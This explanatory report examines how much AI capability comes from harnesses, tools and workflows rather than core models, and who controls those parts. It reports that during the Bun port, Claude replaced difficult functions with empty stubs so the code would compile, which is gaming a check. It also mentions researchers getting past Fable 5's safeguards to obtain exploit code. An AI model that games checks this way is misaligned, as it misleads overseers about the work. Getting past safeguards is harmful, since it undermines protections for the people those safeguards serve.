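Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, divided the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into single moves, the smallest steps possible. In the puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, received a strategy and the disks' current positions, and returned one move and the new positions. The system repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were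 more likely to be wrong.

If errors are independent and each step has only one competing wrong answer, the chance of finishing without an error is (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^−s, where p is the chance that a single answer is right, k is the required lead in votes and s is the number of steps. With p at 99.9% and k at 3, the chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error is 99.9%. Without voting, it is practically zero. The system completed every move correctly, but its errors were not fully independent. The first two votes were both wrong more often than the formula predicts, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

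Voting worked much better here than on the MATH problems because each move was easy, so the right answer was nearly always the most common one. The puzzle is also unusually easy to divide into separate calls, because the positions of the disks contain all the information the next call needs and the strategy was supplied with the task.

Other tasks lose information when a system divides them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and arrangements of agents, all with the same tools and computing budgets. Dividing financial analysis among several agents under a coordinator improved performance by 81% over a single agent. On a planning task in which each step constrained the next, every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Errors multiplied 17-fold when agents worked separately with no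 check on their results, and about fourfold under a coordinator.

*MiroFlow* (2026) describes a case in which one agent misread a low-resolution image and the next agent accepted the conclusion because it lacked the details to check it. A single agent with the whole history in its context could have gone back and corrected the mistake.

The benefit of dividing a task also depends on who designs the division. Anchan and Sen cite an audit in which GPT-5 had to extract investors' transactions from long price tables and calculate the results. Its score rose from 57.0 to 96.5 when experts split the task by investor and used ordinary code to coordinate the parts. Automated methods of dividing the task added at most 6.6 points. GPT-4o, an older model, improved only from 22.1 to 22.6 with the experts' design, presumably because it couldn't do the individual parts reliably.

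### The port of Bun to Rust

In May 2026, the engineer Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Rust appealed to him because its compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes in Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how the work was divided, repeatedly checked and closely supervised. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimates that translating them would have taken three engineers about a year. With Claude, the job took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at the model's public prices.

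| Part | What it did |
|---|---|
| Sumner | Chose a close translation over a redesign, worked out the translation rules with Claude, monitored the output, and decided when to merge |
| Workflow software | Divided files and errors among up to 64 copies of Claude at a time |
| Claude as writer | Translated 1,448 files, then fixed the errors that the compiler and tests reported |
| Claude as reviewer | Looked for faults in each change, with two reviewers per writer |
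| Rust compiler | Produced a list of about 16,000 errors, which became the next round of tasks |
| Test suite | Compared Bun's behaviour with more than a million expected results |

The reviewers received only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. They found serious bugs in code that had already compiled. But they were copies of the same model as the writer and probably shared some of its blind spots, so the compiler and the tests were valuable separate checks. The existing test suite was in a third language, TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version without translation. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

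The project needed human supervision in addition to the checks. Within minutes of starting, copies of Claude began to interfere with one another's unsaved work, and Sumner had to restrict the commands they could use. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some difficult functions with empty ones, which also compile. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions so that they would reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours.

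Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, but some outside evidence suggests that the new version is in use. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found the unreleased version of Bun inside his own copy of Anthropic's Claude Code.

The port still introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that updated the list of files for live reloading was inside an assertion, a check that programmers add to catch mistakes. Zig ran the line in every version, but the Rust form of the assertion is left out of the version that users receive, so the feature worked in debug builds and failed for some users. Sumner's team has since fixed all 19.

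## How much capability lies outside the core model

The port of Bun needed both a strong model and a carefully built workflow, and a single project can't show how much each contributed. To separate the two, some researchers estimate how much more training a model would need to do as well without its tools. Others keep the model fixed, change the harness and compare the scores.

### Compute-equivalent gain

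A calculator improves a model's score on arithmetic and a search engine improves its score on facts, but ten extra points on one test may be much harder to gain than ten on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model, as a common unit. The compute-equivalent gain of a tool or technique is how many times more training compute would give the same improvement. It takes four steps to calculate:

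1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the tool.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the tool.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to score p* without the tool.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a search engine raises a model's score from 50% to 60%, and a model without search would need five times the training compute to reach 60%, the gain is 5.

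Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the published results they used often gave only a lower bound. One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. It outscored GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no tools, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much training compute, so Davidson and colleagues estimated that the gain from tools was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. On general question answering, Toolformer only outscored a model with about seven times its training compute, so the lower bound there is 7. This measure of gain also assumes that developers spend their compute efficiently. GPT-3 was larger than its training data justified, so the true gain could be below 20.

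| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Measured on | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 | Facts, mathematics and dates | 1 |
| Web browser (WebGPT) | More than 13 | Question answering | 1 |
| Retrieval of similar text | More than 43 | Predicting the next word in one data set | Under 1.1 |
| Agent that plans and learns from failed attempts (LATS) | More than 10 | Short programming problems | About 80 |
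| Checker that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 | One mathematics test | 200 |

Most of the techniques studied had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning a model to use them typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. Some of this capability was inside the core model, though. The largest gain, more than 3,900, came from fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, which changes the weights and adds no tools.

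A gain of 20 on arithmetic doesn't make a model as useful overall as one with 20 times the training compute, because extra training improves many skills and a calculator improves only one. The measure also ignores running costs and the work of the engineers who build the tool. Davidson and colleagues couldn't say how gains combine, or whether they grow or shrink as models get larger. For some questions, a tool's gain has no finite value. A search engine can find this week's mortgage rate, for example, but no amount of training last year could have taught it to a model.

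These estimates describe models from around 2020 to 2023, many of which had no training in using tools. Developers now train most models to use tools, so comparing a current model with and without them is less informative about how people use it. The studies from 2026 mostly compare one harness with another and report differences in score or cost without converting them into training compute.

### Studies that found large differences

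Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 improve its own harness. They used Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands. The first harness's only tool was the command line. After each round, one copy of GPT-5.4 worked out why tasks had failed, and another edited the harness's tools, memory and instructions. The second copy had to predict which tasks each edit would fix, and the system undid edits that didn't work.

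Ten rounds raised the success rate from 69.7% to 77.0%, with no change to the weights. OpenAI's own harness, Codex, scored 71.9%. The new memory, which held 12 lessons from earlier failures, accounted for much of the improvement. Adding only the memory to the first harness raised the score to 75.3%, while adding only the new instructions lowered it to 67.4%.

*The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) compiled 64 pairs of published results in which the same model took the same test in two different harnesses. The pairs covered nine tests of software repair, web research, customer service and similar work. The median difference between the two scores was 15.6 points. The largest was 48 points, on a small set of software repairs. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 6% on these in a general-purpose harness and 54% in one built for such repairs.

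In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks, when the models are of similar ability. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in the same harness. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that harness to Anthropic's Claude Code.

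### Studies that found small differences

For *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a study for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Vats and Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Switching harnesses changed each model's success rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. But the tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. The harnesses also failed in different ways. For example, with both models, one harness tended to sit idle until time ran out.

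In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) added a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. They reran the same model in the same harness to measure how much the results varied, because an agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next with nothing changed. They tested seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in open-source software. The table shows how many outcomes changed on the 45 hardest tasks, each of which would take a programmer more than an hour.

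| Change between two runs | Tasks with a different outcome (median) |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Different harness | 13% |
| Different model | 26% |

Two of the harnesses had very different designs. Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800 and offers only a command line. Yet on 445 easier tasks, their success rates differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models.

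The choice of harness did matter for some models. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in a third harness, OpenCode, than in the other two, probably because Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a response reached the length limit and OpenCode didn't. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. A builder therefore can't choose a harness based on results with a different model.

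Cost varied more than success here too, though not for every model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, but with Claude Opus 5.5 the difference was under 10%. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research centre imec, compared Codex, Claude Code and a smaller harness called Pi on 64 software tasks. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each harness solved 32 or 33 tasks, but renting the computers cost about $23 with Codex and $45 with either of the others.

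### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of harnesses. Donahue often compared a harness built for a type of task with a general-purpose one, and the specialised harness won 34 of the 36 such comparisons. Liu and Han compared three finished products that programmers already use. A poor or unsuitable harness can lower a model's score by dozens of points, but the choice among good ones makes little difference to the success rate. A poor connection to the test can also make a good harness look bad. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

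Donahue's method also favours large differences. For some of the tests, he took the highest and lowest scores published for each model. Because scores vary by chance, the gap between the best and worst of many results will be wide even if the harnesses are equally good. Liu and Han cite ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified whose scores differed by up to 6 points. They calculate that with only 45 tasks, even a true 13-point difference would show up clearly only about half the time.

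A good harness helps more when the context window is small. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The plain version of the harness kept the whole conversation in the context and stopped when the conversation no longer fitted. The improved version shortened old tool results and warned the model when it kept repeating a failed command. With a window of 20,480 tokens, the model solved 43 tasks with the plain version and 72 with the improved one. With 262,144 tokens, it solved similar numbers with both. Long contexts take up a lot of memory on AI chips, so a good harness probably matters most to people who run small models on their own machines.

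Zhang and colleagues reasonably limit their claim to longer tasks, which fill more of the context window. But a task that takes a person a long time doesn't necessarily demand much of the harness. On the hardest tasks in Liu and Han's study, Qwen3.8-27B ran out of context in 11 of 45 attempts with mini-SWE-agent, which never shortens the conversation. Most of those attempts were on tasks that the model also failed in the other harnesses. Neither study settles whether the harness matters more than the model. Replacing the model changed results more than replacing the harness in Liu and Han's study, but this is to be expected because their seven models ranged from small open-weight ones to Claude Opus 5.5.

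Tuning can also exaggerate a gain. Lin and colleagues measured the rise to 77.0% on the same 89 tasks they had used to improve the harness. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated most of the method on a corrected version of the test but held out 34 tasks. On those tasks, three models averaged 63.2% with both the original harness and the tuned one. On the full set of tasks, with five attempts at each, the evolving harness solved 79.0% and the original solved 82.0%.

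Lin and colleagues had their own evidence that the improvements were general. The finished harness raised the scores of three models from other companies by 5.1 to 10.1 points, but on the same 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised GPT-5.4's score from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two more tasks out of 500, though it used 12% fewer tokens. The improvements helped several models on Terminal-Bench but carried over little to other software work.

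Developers can also tailor a model to a particular harness. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when run in another.

How much capability lies outside the core model also depends on the type of task. Wang and colleagues suggest that a command line and a short prompt are enough for most of what current models can do on Terminal-Bench. In their tests on unfamiliar puzzle games, letting the agent rewrite its own harness as it played raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3% to 77.5%. The agents wrote their own tools, such as one that compared successive images of the game to show what an action had changed.

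### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

Those games came from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an agent gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The agent's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

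The adaptation grew out of a dispute over an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blames its low score on two features of the official harness at the time:

- After every action, the harness threw away the model's private reasoning, the working it writes before it answers. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn.
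- Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages.

OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them (a step called compaction), as its own products already did. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

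ARC Prize now publishes scores for both a standard and an adapted harness. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both setups for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one, which was also cheaper to run. At low reasoning effort, the gap was far larger, with scores of 17.5% and 98.0%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, confirms that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score also required the adapted harness.

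So the extra 30 points came from the harness giving the model back its own earlier reasoning, not from a search engine, a code interpreter or any new information about the games. It is hard to credit the gain to the model or the harness alone, because the model produced the reasoning and the harness preserved it. The standard score is still useful for comparing models that have to rely on their own notes, while the adapted score is closer to what OpenAI's customers get. Customers can get that performance only through OpenAI, since the preserved reasoning is hidden even from ARC Prize and an outside builder can't copy it into a separate notes folder.

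### Whether a better system can replace a stronger core

How concentrated capability is depends partly on whether someone with a weaker core model can catch up by building better parts around it. Lin et al. and Wang et al. both tested pairs of models with and without the same improvement. The table gives the models' scores as percentages. "Plain" means one attempt in a simple or standard harness.

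| Test and improvement | Models (weaker; stronger) | Weaker, plain | Weaker, improved | Stronger, plain | Stronger, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2, evolved harness | DeepSeek-V4-Flash; GPT-5.4 | 51.7 | 61.8 | 69.7 | 77.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, five attempts, model picks one | GPT-5.4 mini; GPT-5.4 | 59.4 | 62.9 | 75.3 | 79.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, five attempts, tests pick one | GPT-5.4 mini; GPT-5.4 | 56.9 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 87.1 |
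| ARC-AGI-3 public games, agent edits its harness | GPT-5.6 Terra; Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6 | 38.2 | 44.3 | 77.5 |

With tests to pick out a correct attempt, GPT-5.4 mini closed about nine-tenths of the gap with the plain GPT-5.4 and passed Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 69.9% with one attempt. When the mini model revised its work after each failed test, it reached 77.6%, slightly above the plain GPT-5.4. But both methods relied on Terminal-Bench's own marking tests, which real users seldom have. When the model had to choose among its own attempts, it closed only about a fifth of the gap.

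The stronger core can use the same improvement. In the games, this left the gap between the two cores almost unchanged, at about 39 points. With tests to pick the answer, the gap narrowed from 19 points to 13. A better system therefore helps a weaker core most when the rival hasn't built one.

Ready-made harnesses did less to make up for a weaker core. On the 45 hardest tasks in Liu and Han's study, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 in every harness, while none of the smaller or cheaper models solved more than 27. Search can help more when a model lacks knowledge, as it did for Ponkshe and colleagues' small models.

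It is less clear how long such an advantage lasts. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute compared the strongest available model in a very basic harness with the strongest model in the best harness built by outside developers, using SWE-bench results up to October 2025. The better harness helped most in late 2024, when it raised the average success rate by almost 40%. New models in the basic harness did not match the best agent built on the previous generation, which suggests that a good harness improved performance at least as much as a new generation of models did.

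The difference was smaller in AISI's latest tests. AISI couldn't tell whether harnesses had become less important, scores were approaching the test's ceiling, or developers hadn't yet built good harnesses for the newest models. In Donahue's pairs, the difference grew slightly with newer and more capable models. But that trend depends on which harnesses people happened to submit, and Liu and Han found little difference between good harnesses on newer models.

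On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's two settings gave a much shorter lead. They raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 38.3%, and GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% in the standard harness without them. The two models played different sets of games, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. Developers can also train the next model to do what a harness does, which removes the advantage for everyone who built that function separately.

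Even a one-generation lead could be valuable to people who use open-weight models, since the best of these are only months behind the best closed models. A well-built system around an open-weight model could match the newest closed model in a plain harness. It would be less likely to match that model in its developer's own product, which already has a good harness.

### Trask's claim about networks of smaller models

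Andrew Trask, founder of the privacy software non-profit OpenMined, claimed in 2026 that networks of smaller models beat frontier systems, the most capable ones available. If this is true in general, no company could keep a lead just by training the largest model.

Different models have different strengths. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) ran four small open-weight models in five harnesses on 413 software faults. Each model solved some faults that no other model solved in any harness. Some of these successes were probably luck, but Liu and Han's reruns suggest that not all were. On 15 tasks, exactly one of two Qwen models succeeded in each of two runs, and on 10 of those tasks it was the same model both times. They found no such pattern between harnesses. A network that always picked the right model's answer would therefore beat each of its members.

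Picking the right answer is the difficult part. Software can do this when it has reliable tests, and GPT-5.4 mini's results suggest how much that can help a small model. On open-ended work, the network has the limitations described in the previous section: model judges miss errors, different models can fail on the same problems, and dividing a task can make the result worse.

A specialised system can still rival a frontier model on a narrow task. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open-source system that can run offline and so doesn't need a closed model. That score is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% in the standard harness, but far below its 100% in the adapted one. The competition and the public rankings may use different games, and Tufa Labs entered a contest for this one test, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra is a general-purpose model.

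Trask's claim is plausible for tasks where answers can be checked reliably, or for narrow tasks that justify building a special system, but the evidence doesn't support it for capability in general. A frontier developer can also build a network from its own stronger models. In all four comparisons in the table above, the stronger core stayed ahead once both cores had the same improvement.

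## Who controls the capability when it is spread over many parts

A stronger core model helps only people who have access to it, and the same is true of every other part of a system. The bank in the earlier example rents its core model, buys search results from a second company and keeps its own customer notes. Either supplier could raise its prices, change its product or refuse to serve the bank. How much this would hurt the bank depends on how many other suppliers there are and how much work it takes to switch.

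| Part | Suppliers | Ease of replacement | What an owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core model | A few for the strongest closed models, more for open-weight ones | Easy, but often with some loss of quality | Withdraw it, ration it or refuse a customer |
| Computing power | A few very large cloud companies, smaller ones, or the user's own machine | Easy for small models, hard for the largest | Raise prices or refuse a customer |
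| Search index | Two very large ones and several smaller ones | Moderate | End outside access or return less |
| Specialised tools | Thousands | Easy for free programs, hard for services with unique data | Limit or close the connection |
| Stored memory | Usually one, the app that recorded it | Hard, unless the notes are ordinary files | Refuse to export it |
| Harness | Many, including free ones | Easy | Little, if the code is open |
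| Connecting protocol | One main standard | Hard, but anyone can use it | Change the specification |
| Access to users | A few products with very large audiences | Very hard | Favour its own assistant or tools |

### Core models

Switching core models is technically simple because they all take in text and return text. Cursor, a code editor built around language models, lets users pick models from several developers. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025), a policy brief for the Social Science Research Council, also describes OpenRouter, a service that lets a builder switch models automatically according to price or features. Switching may still reduce quality, since a harness that suits one model can work badly with another.

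Users can lose access to a closed model with almost no warning. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control order on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

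The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers got the model to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that this capability was not unusual, since every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government's letter gave no details of its concern to weigh against it.

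Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days, with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also stopped harmless coding requests more often and passed them to an older model. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to cooperate with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the limits. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to secure AI of its own.

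Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so its customers could switch to the slightly older Opus 4.8. A similar order to the developer of an open-weight model would not have cut off builders who already ran it on their own machines.

Developers also ration their strongest models. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its most capable model at the time to only about 50 vetted partners, as the political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) notes in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, at the government's request. Public access can be limited too. For the first week after Fable 5 came back, most subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it, and after that they had to use credits. Stanger accepts that Anthropic's April decision may have been responsible, given what such a model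 can do, but she objects that one private company made it alone.

A developer may also refuse a particular customer. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would wind down its supply of models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. Its contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners. In the meantime, it withheld future models, including Astra, which it was about to release. OpenAI said it was acting because companies run by Elon Musk had broken contracts before. But SpaceX owns xAI, which trains rival models, and OpenAI sells a coding agent that competes with Cursor, so OpenAI had commercial reasons as well.

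Cursor's users can still choose models from other developers. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, adds that they may be able to connect Cursor to OpenAI through their own accounts, though several of Cursor's most convenient features work only with models that Cursor supplies. In 2025, Anthropic similarly cut off direct access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, temporarily, when OpenAI was about to buy it. Both companies lost access because of who was buying them, not because of anything their users did.

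### Computing power

An open-weight model is free to download, but somebody has to pay for the chips that run it. Schiestle and Imbrie describe growing concentration among the major cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Stanger cites an estimate that the largest of them will spend $700 billion on new infrastructure in 2026, and one leading AI developer has promised a single cloud provider $250 billion in purchases, amounts that few newcomers could match.

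Cloud companies often compete with their own customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude through their clouds, for instance, and Google also develops a rival model, Gemini. A cloud company could therefore favour its own model on price or supply.

Small models give a builder more choice. In May 2026, NVIDIA and Microsoft announced RTX Spark, a laptop chip that can run a model with 120 billion parameters, which Stanger describes as approaching frontier capability. That description is generous, because the largest open-weight models have more than ten times as many parameters. At four bits per weight, a 120-billion-parameter model needs 60 gigabytes of memory and a 1.6-trillion-parameter model needs 800. Anyone running the larger model has to rent or buy far more equipment than a laptop.

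### Search indexes and specialised tools

Many smaller search engines and software developers used to rent Microsoft's index of the web through the Bing Search APIs. An API lets one program request data or actions from another. In May 2025, Microsoft gave three months' notice that it would close the Bing APIs. heise online's *Now AI agents are coming* points out that Google offered no such interface to its results, so developers could not simply move to the largest competitor.

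When Microsoft retired its Bing Search APIs, it offered a replacement designed for AI agents. PPC Land's *Microsoft ends Bing Search APIs on August 11* (2025) reports that the replacement costs 40% to 483% more. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft will retire Bing Search APIs on August 11, 2026* (the headline has the wrong year), developers complained that it returned summaries instead of raw results. Builders therefore lose control as well as paying more, because their core model can no longer read and evaluate the pages directly. Big customers such as DuckDuckGo kept their access to the old APIs.

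The market survived, though. Microsoft had already raised its prices up to tenfold after ChatGPT appeared, and many customers had responded by building their own indexes. Brave, Mojeek, You.com and Exa now offer similar services. A builder can switch to one of them in about a day, but the results may be worse, and Ponkshe and colleagues' tests showed that a small model depends heavily on its search engine.

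The largest model developers also depend on other companies' search indexes. O'Reilly's *MCP in Practice* (2025) reports that OpenAI used an outside service that scrapes Google's results, copying them from the web pages that people see.

Specialised tools vary more in who controls them. A builder who has downloaded a free program such as the chess engine Stockfish can keep using it forever. A builder who connects to Slack, the workplace messaging service, depends on Slack for access because only Slack has the messages. Moure and colleagues describe how Salesforce, Slack's owner, limited the access of Glean, a company whose product searches a firm's internal data, while launching a competing product. Reddit, Twitter and Meta have also closed interfaces or put them behind a paywall. A builder cannot engineer a substitute for data that only one company holds, unless the customer can export it.

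### Memory, harnesses and users

Stored memory can tie people to a service even when a better model is available elsewhere, because an assistant that has recorded a year of someone's projects and preferences gives more useful answers than a new one. In 2025, OpenAI did not let other developers read a user's ChatGPT memories, even with the user's consent. Meta drew on people's Facebook and Instagram history to personalise its own chatbot, but offered outside developers no way to fetch the full profile. Stanger wrote in September 2026 that people still couldn't take their accumulated context to a rival service.

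The bank avoids this problem by keeping its notes in its own files, which any harness can load into any core model. Ordinary users could do the same, but most will accept whatever memory comes with their assistant.

Harnesses are the easiest part to replace. Free ones such as Goose and Pi are open source, so no owner can take them away, and Liu and Han found that good harnesses perform about equally well. Much of the tinkering also happens in the harness. In an essay by Moure's co-author Tim O'Reilly, the engineer Addy Osmani says that "almost nobody I work with is tinkering with weights" but that they constantly rewrite the harness and the files around it. An outside harness can still lack access to what a closed developer keeps private, such as the hidden reasoning behind GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

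Access to users is probably the hardest part to copy. Google has put Gemini into its Workspace programs, Microsoft has put Copilot into its office software, and Meta offers an assistant in nearly every app it owns. These products reach people who never went looking for an AI product, while an independent builder has to persuade them to install something new. Independent builders can still succeed, as Cursor did when it went from no revenue to over $100 million a year in 18 months against competitors with far more users and data.

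### What an open protocol makes replaceable

Before there was a common standard, developers had to write a separate connection between each AI application and each outside service. Linking 20 applications to 500 services would take 10,000 connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a shared set of rules for these connections. Each service needs one MCP server, a program that lists the available tools and carries out requests, and each application needs one MCP client to send those requests. The same 20 applications and 500 services now need only 520 pieces of software.

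A builder can therefore replace the core model, the harness or the whole application without rewriting the connections. A small company can also offer a tool to users of every major assistant at once.

In December 2025 Anthropic gave the MCP standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* names OpenAI and the payments company Block as the fund's other founders, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon among its supporters. Large companies still have plenty of influence over how the protocol develops, but none of them can charge for it or keep a competitor out. McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, describes a formal policy for retiring old features, which should protect builders from sudden changes.

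MCP doesn't require anyone to share data. A Slack server can fetch only the messages that Slack's API makes available, and an assistant's memory stays with that assistant unless the company behind it offers a server for it. A standard connection also doesn't create a second search index, a cheaper chip or an equally capable core model.

Use of MCP also seems to be concentrated. *MCP in Practice* counted the GitHub stars, which programmers give to projects they like, of 2,874 servers. The top ten servers had 45.7% of the stars, and the top 10% had 88.3%. Stars are a poor measure of use, because people can star a project and never run it. Popularity also gives a server's owner little power if users have their own copies. Only three of the top ten depended on a single cloud service, and two others, including one for the 3D modelling program Blender, worked without an internet connection.

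The most popular server, Browser Use, lets a model operate a web browser by clicking buttons and filling in forms. This is slow and uses many tokens, but it works on services that offer no API or tightly restrict it. A company that closes its API can therefore lose control of how agents reach its service, at least until it learns to block them.

Open standards have not prevented concentration in the past. Anyone can build a web browser or an email service on open protocols, yet Google dominates both. Use of MCP could become concentrated too, since every new server also makes the leading assistants more useful. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level. The foundation gives no totals, so the January level may have been very low. But the growth suggests that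 many outside tools now reach people through ChatGPT, where OpenAI decides how users find them.

Moure and colleagues propose laws to cover what the protocol can't. Large platforms would have to let approved applications read a user's data and act on the user's behalf, with the user's consent, and AI companies would have to make memory portable. Their precedent is banking, where European Union rules require banks to give licensed companies free access to customers' account data and payment functions. In the United States, banks and financial technology companies developed a voluntary standard for sharing data, which 114 million customer connections now use. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, complains that intermediaries create security risks and strain banks' systems. Security is at least as serious a concern for AI memory, which can include medical details or private confessions and,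 unlike a bank statement, has no standard format.

### How techniques move from the system into the model

Control also shifts when a developer trains a model to do something that previously needed separate parts. Schiestle and Imbrie call this system-to-model innovation. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had one network that suggested moves and another that estimated the chance of winning from a position. A search program used both to look ahead. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, had a single network for both jobs, so what it learned for one could help with the other. After 72 hours of training on four of Google's AI chips, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo by 100 games to none. AlphaGo had trained for months and used 48 chips.

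The merger does not explain all of the improvement. AlphaGo Zero also learned entirely by playing against itself, without copying human games, and it still relied on a separate search program. One company owned both versions, so the change did not affect who held the capability.

Chain-of-thought prompting passed from researchers and users to a model developer. They had found that models solved more problems when the prompt told them to reason step by step. OpenAI then trained this behaviour into o1, released in September 2024, by rewarding reasoning that led to good answers. Users no longer needed the special prompt, and the model did better the longer it reasoned.

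The Chinese company DeepSeek announced its own reasoning model, R1, that November, and a week later Alibaba released one that anyone could download. Reasoning at length also changed what a small developer could afford. Noam Brown of OpenAI suggested that spending $0.15 on an answer instead of $0.01 could give the same improvement as raising the training budget from $1 billion to $10 billion. At an extra 14 cents per answer, a developer would spend the $9 billion it saved on training after about 64 billion answers. A company with hundreds of millions of users could give that many answers, but a small one probably never would.

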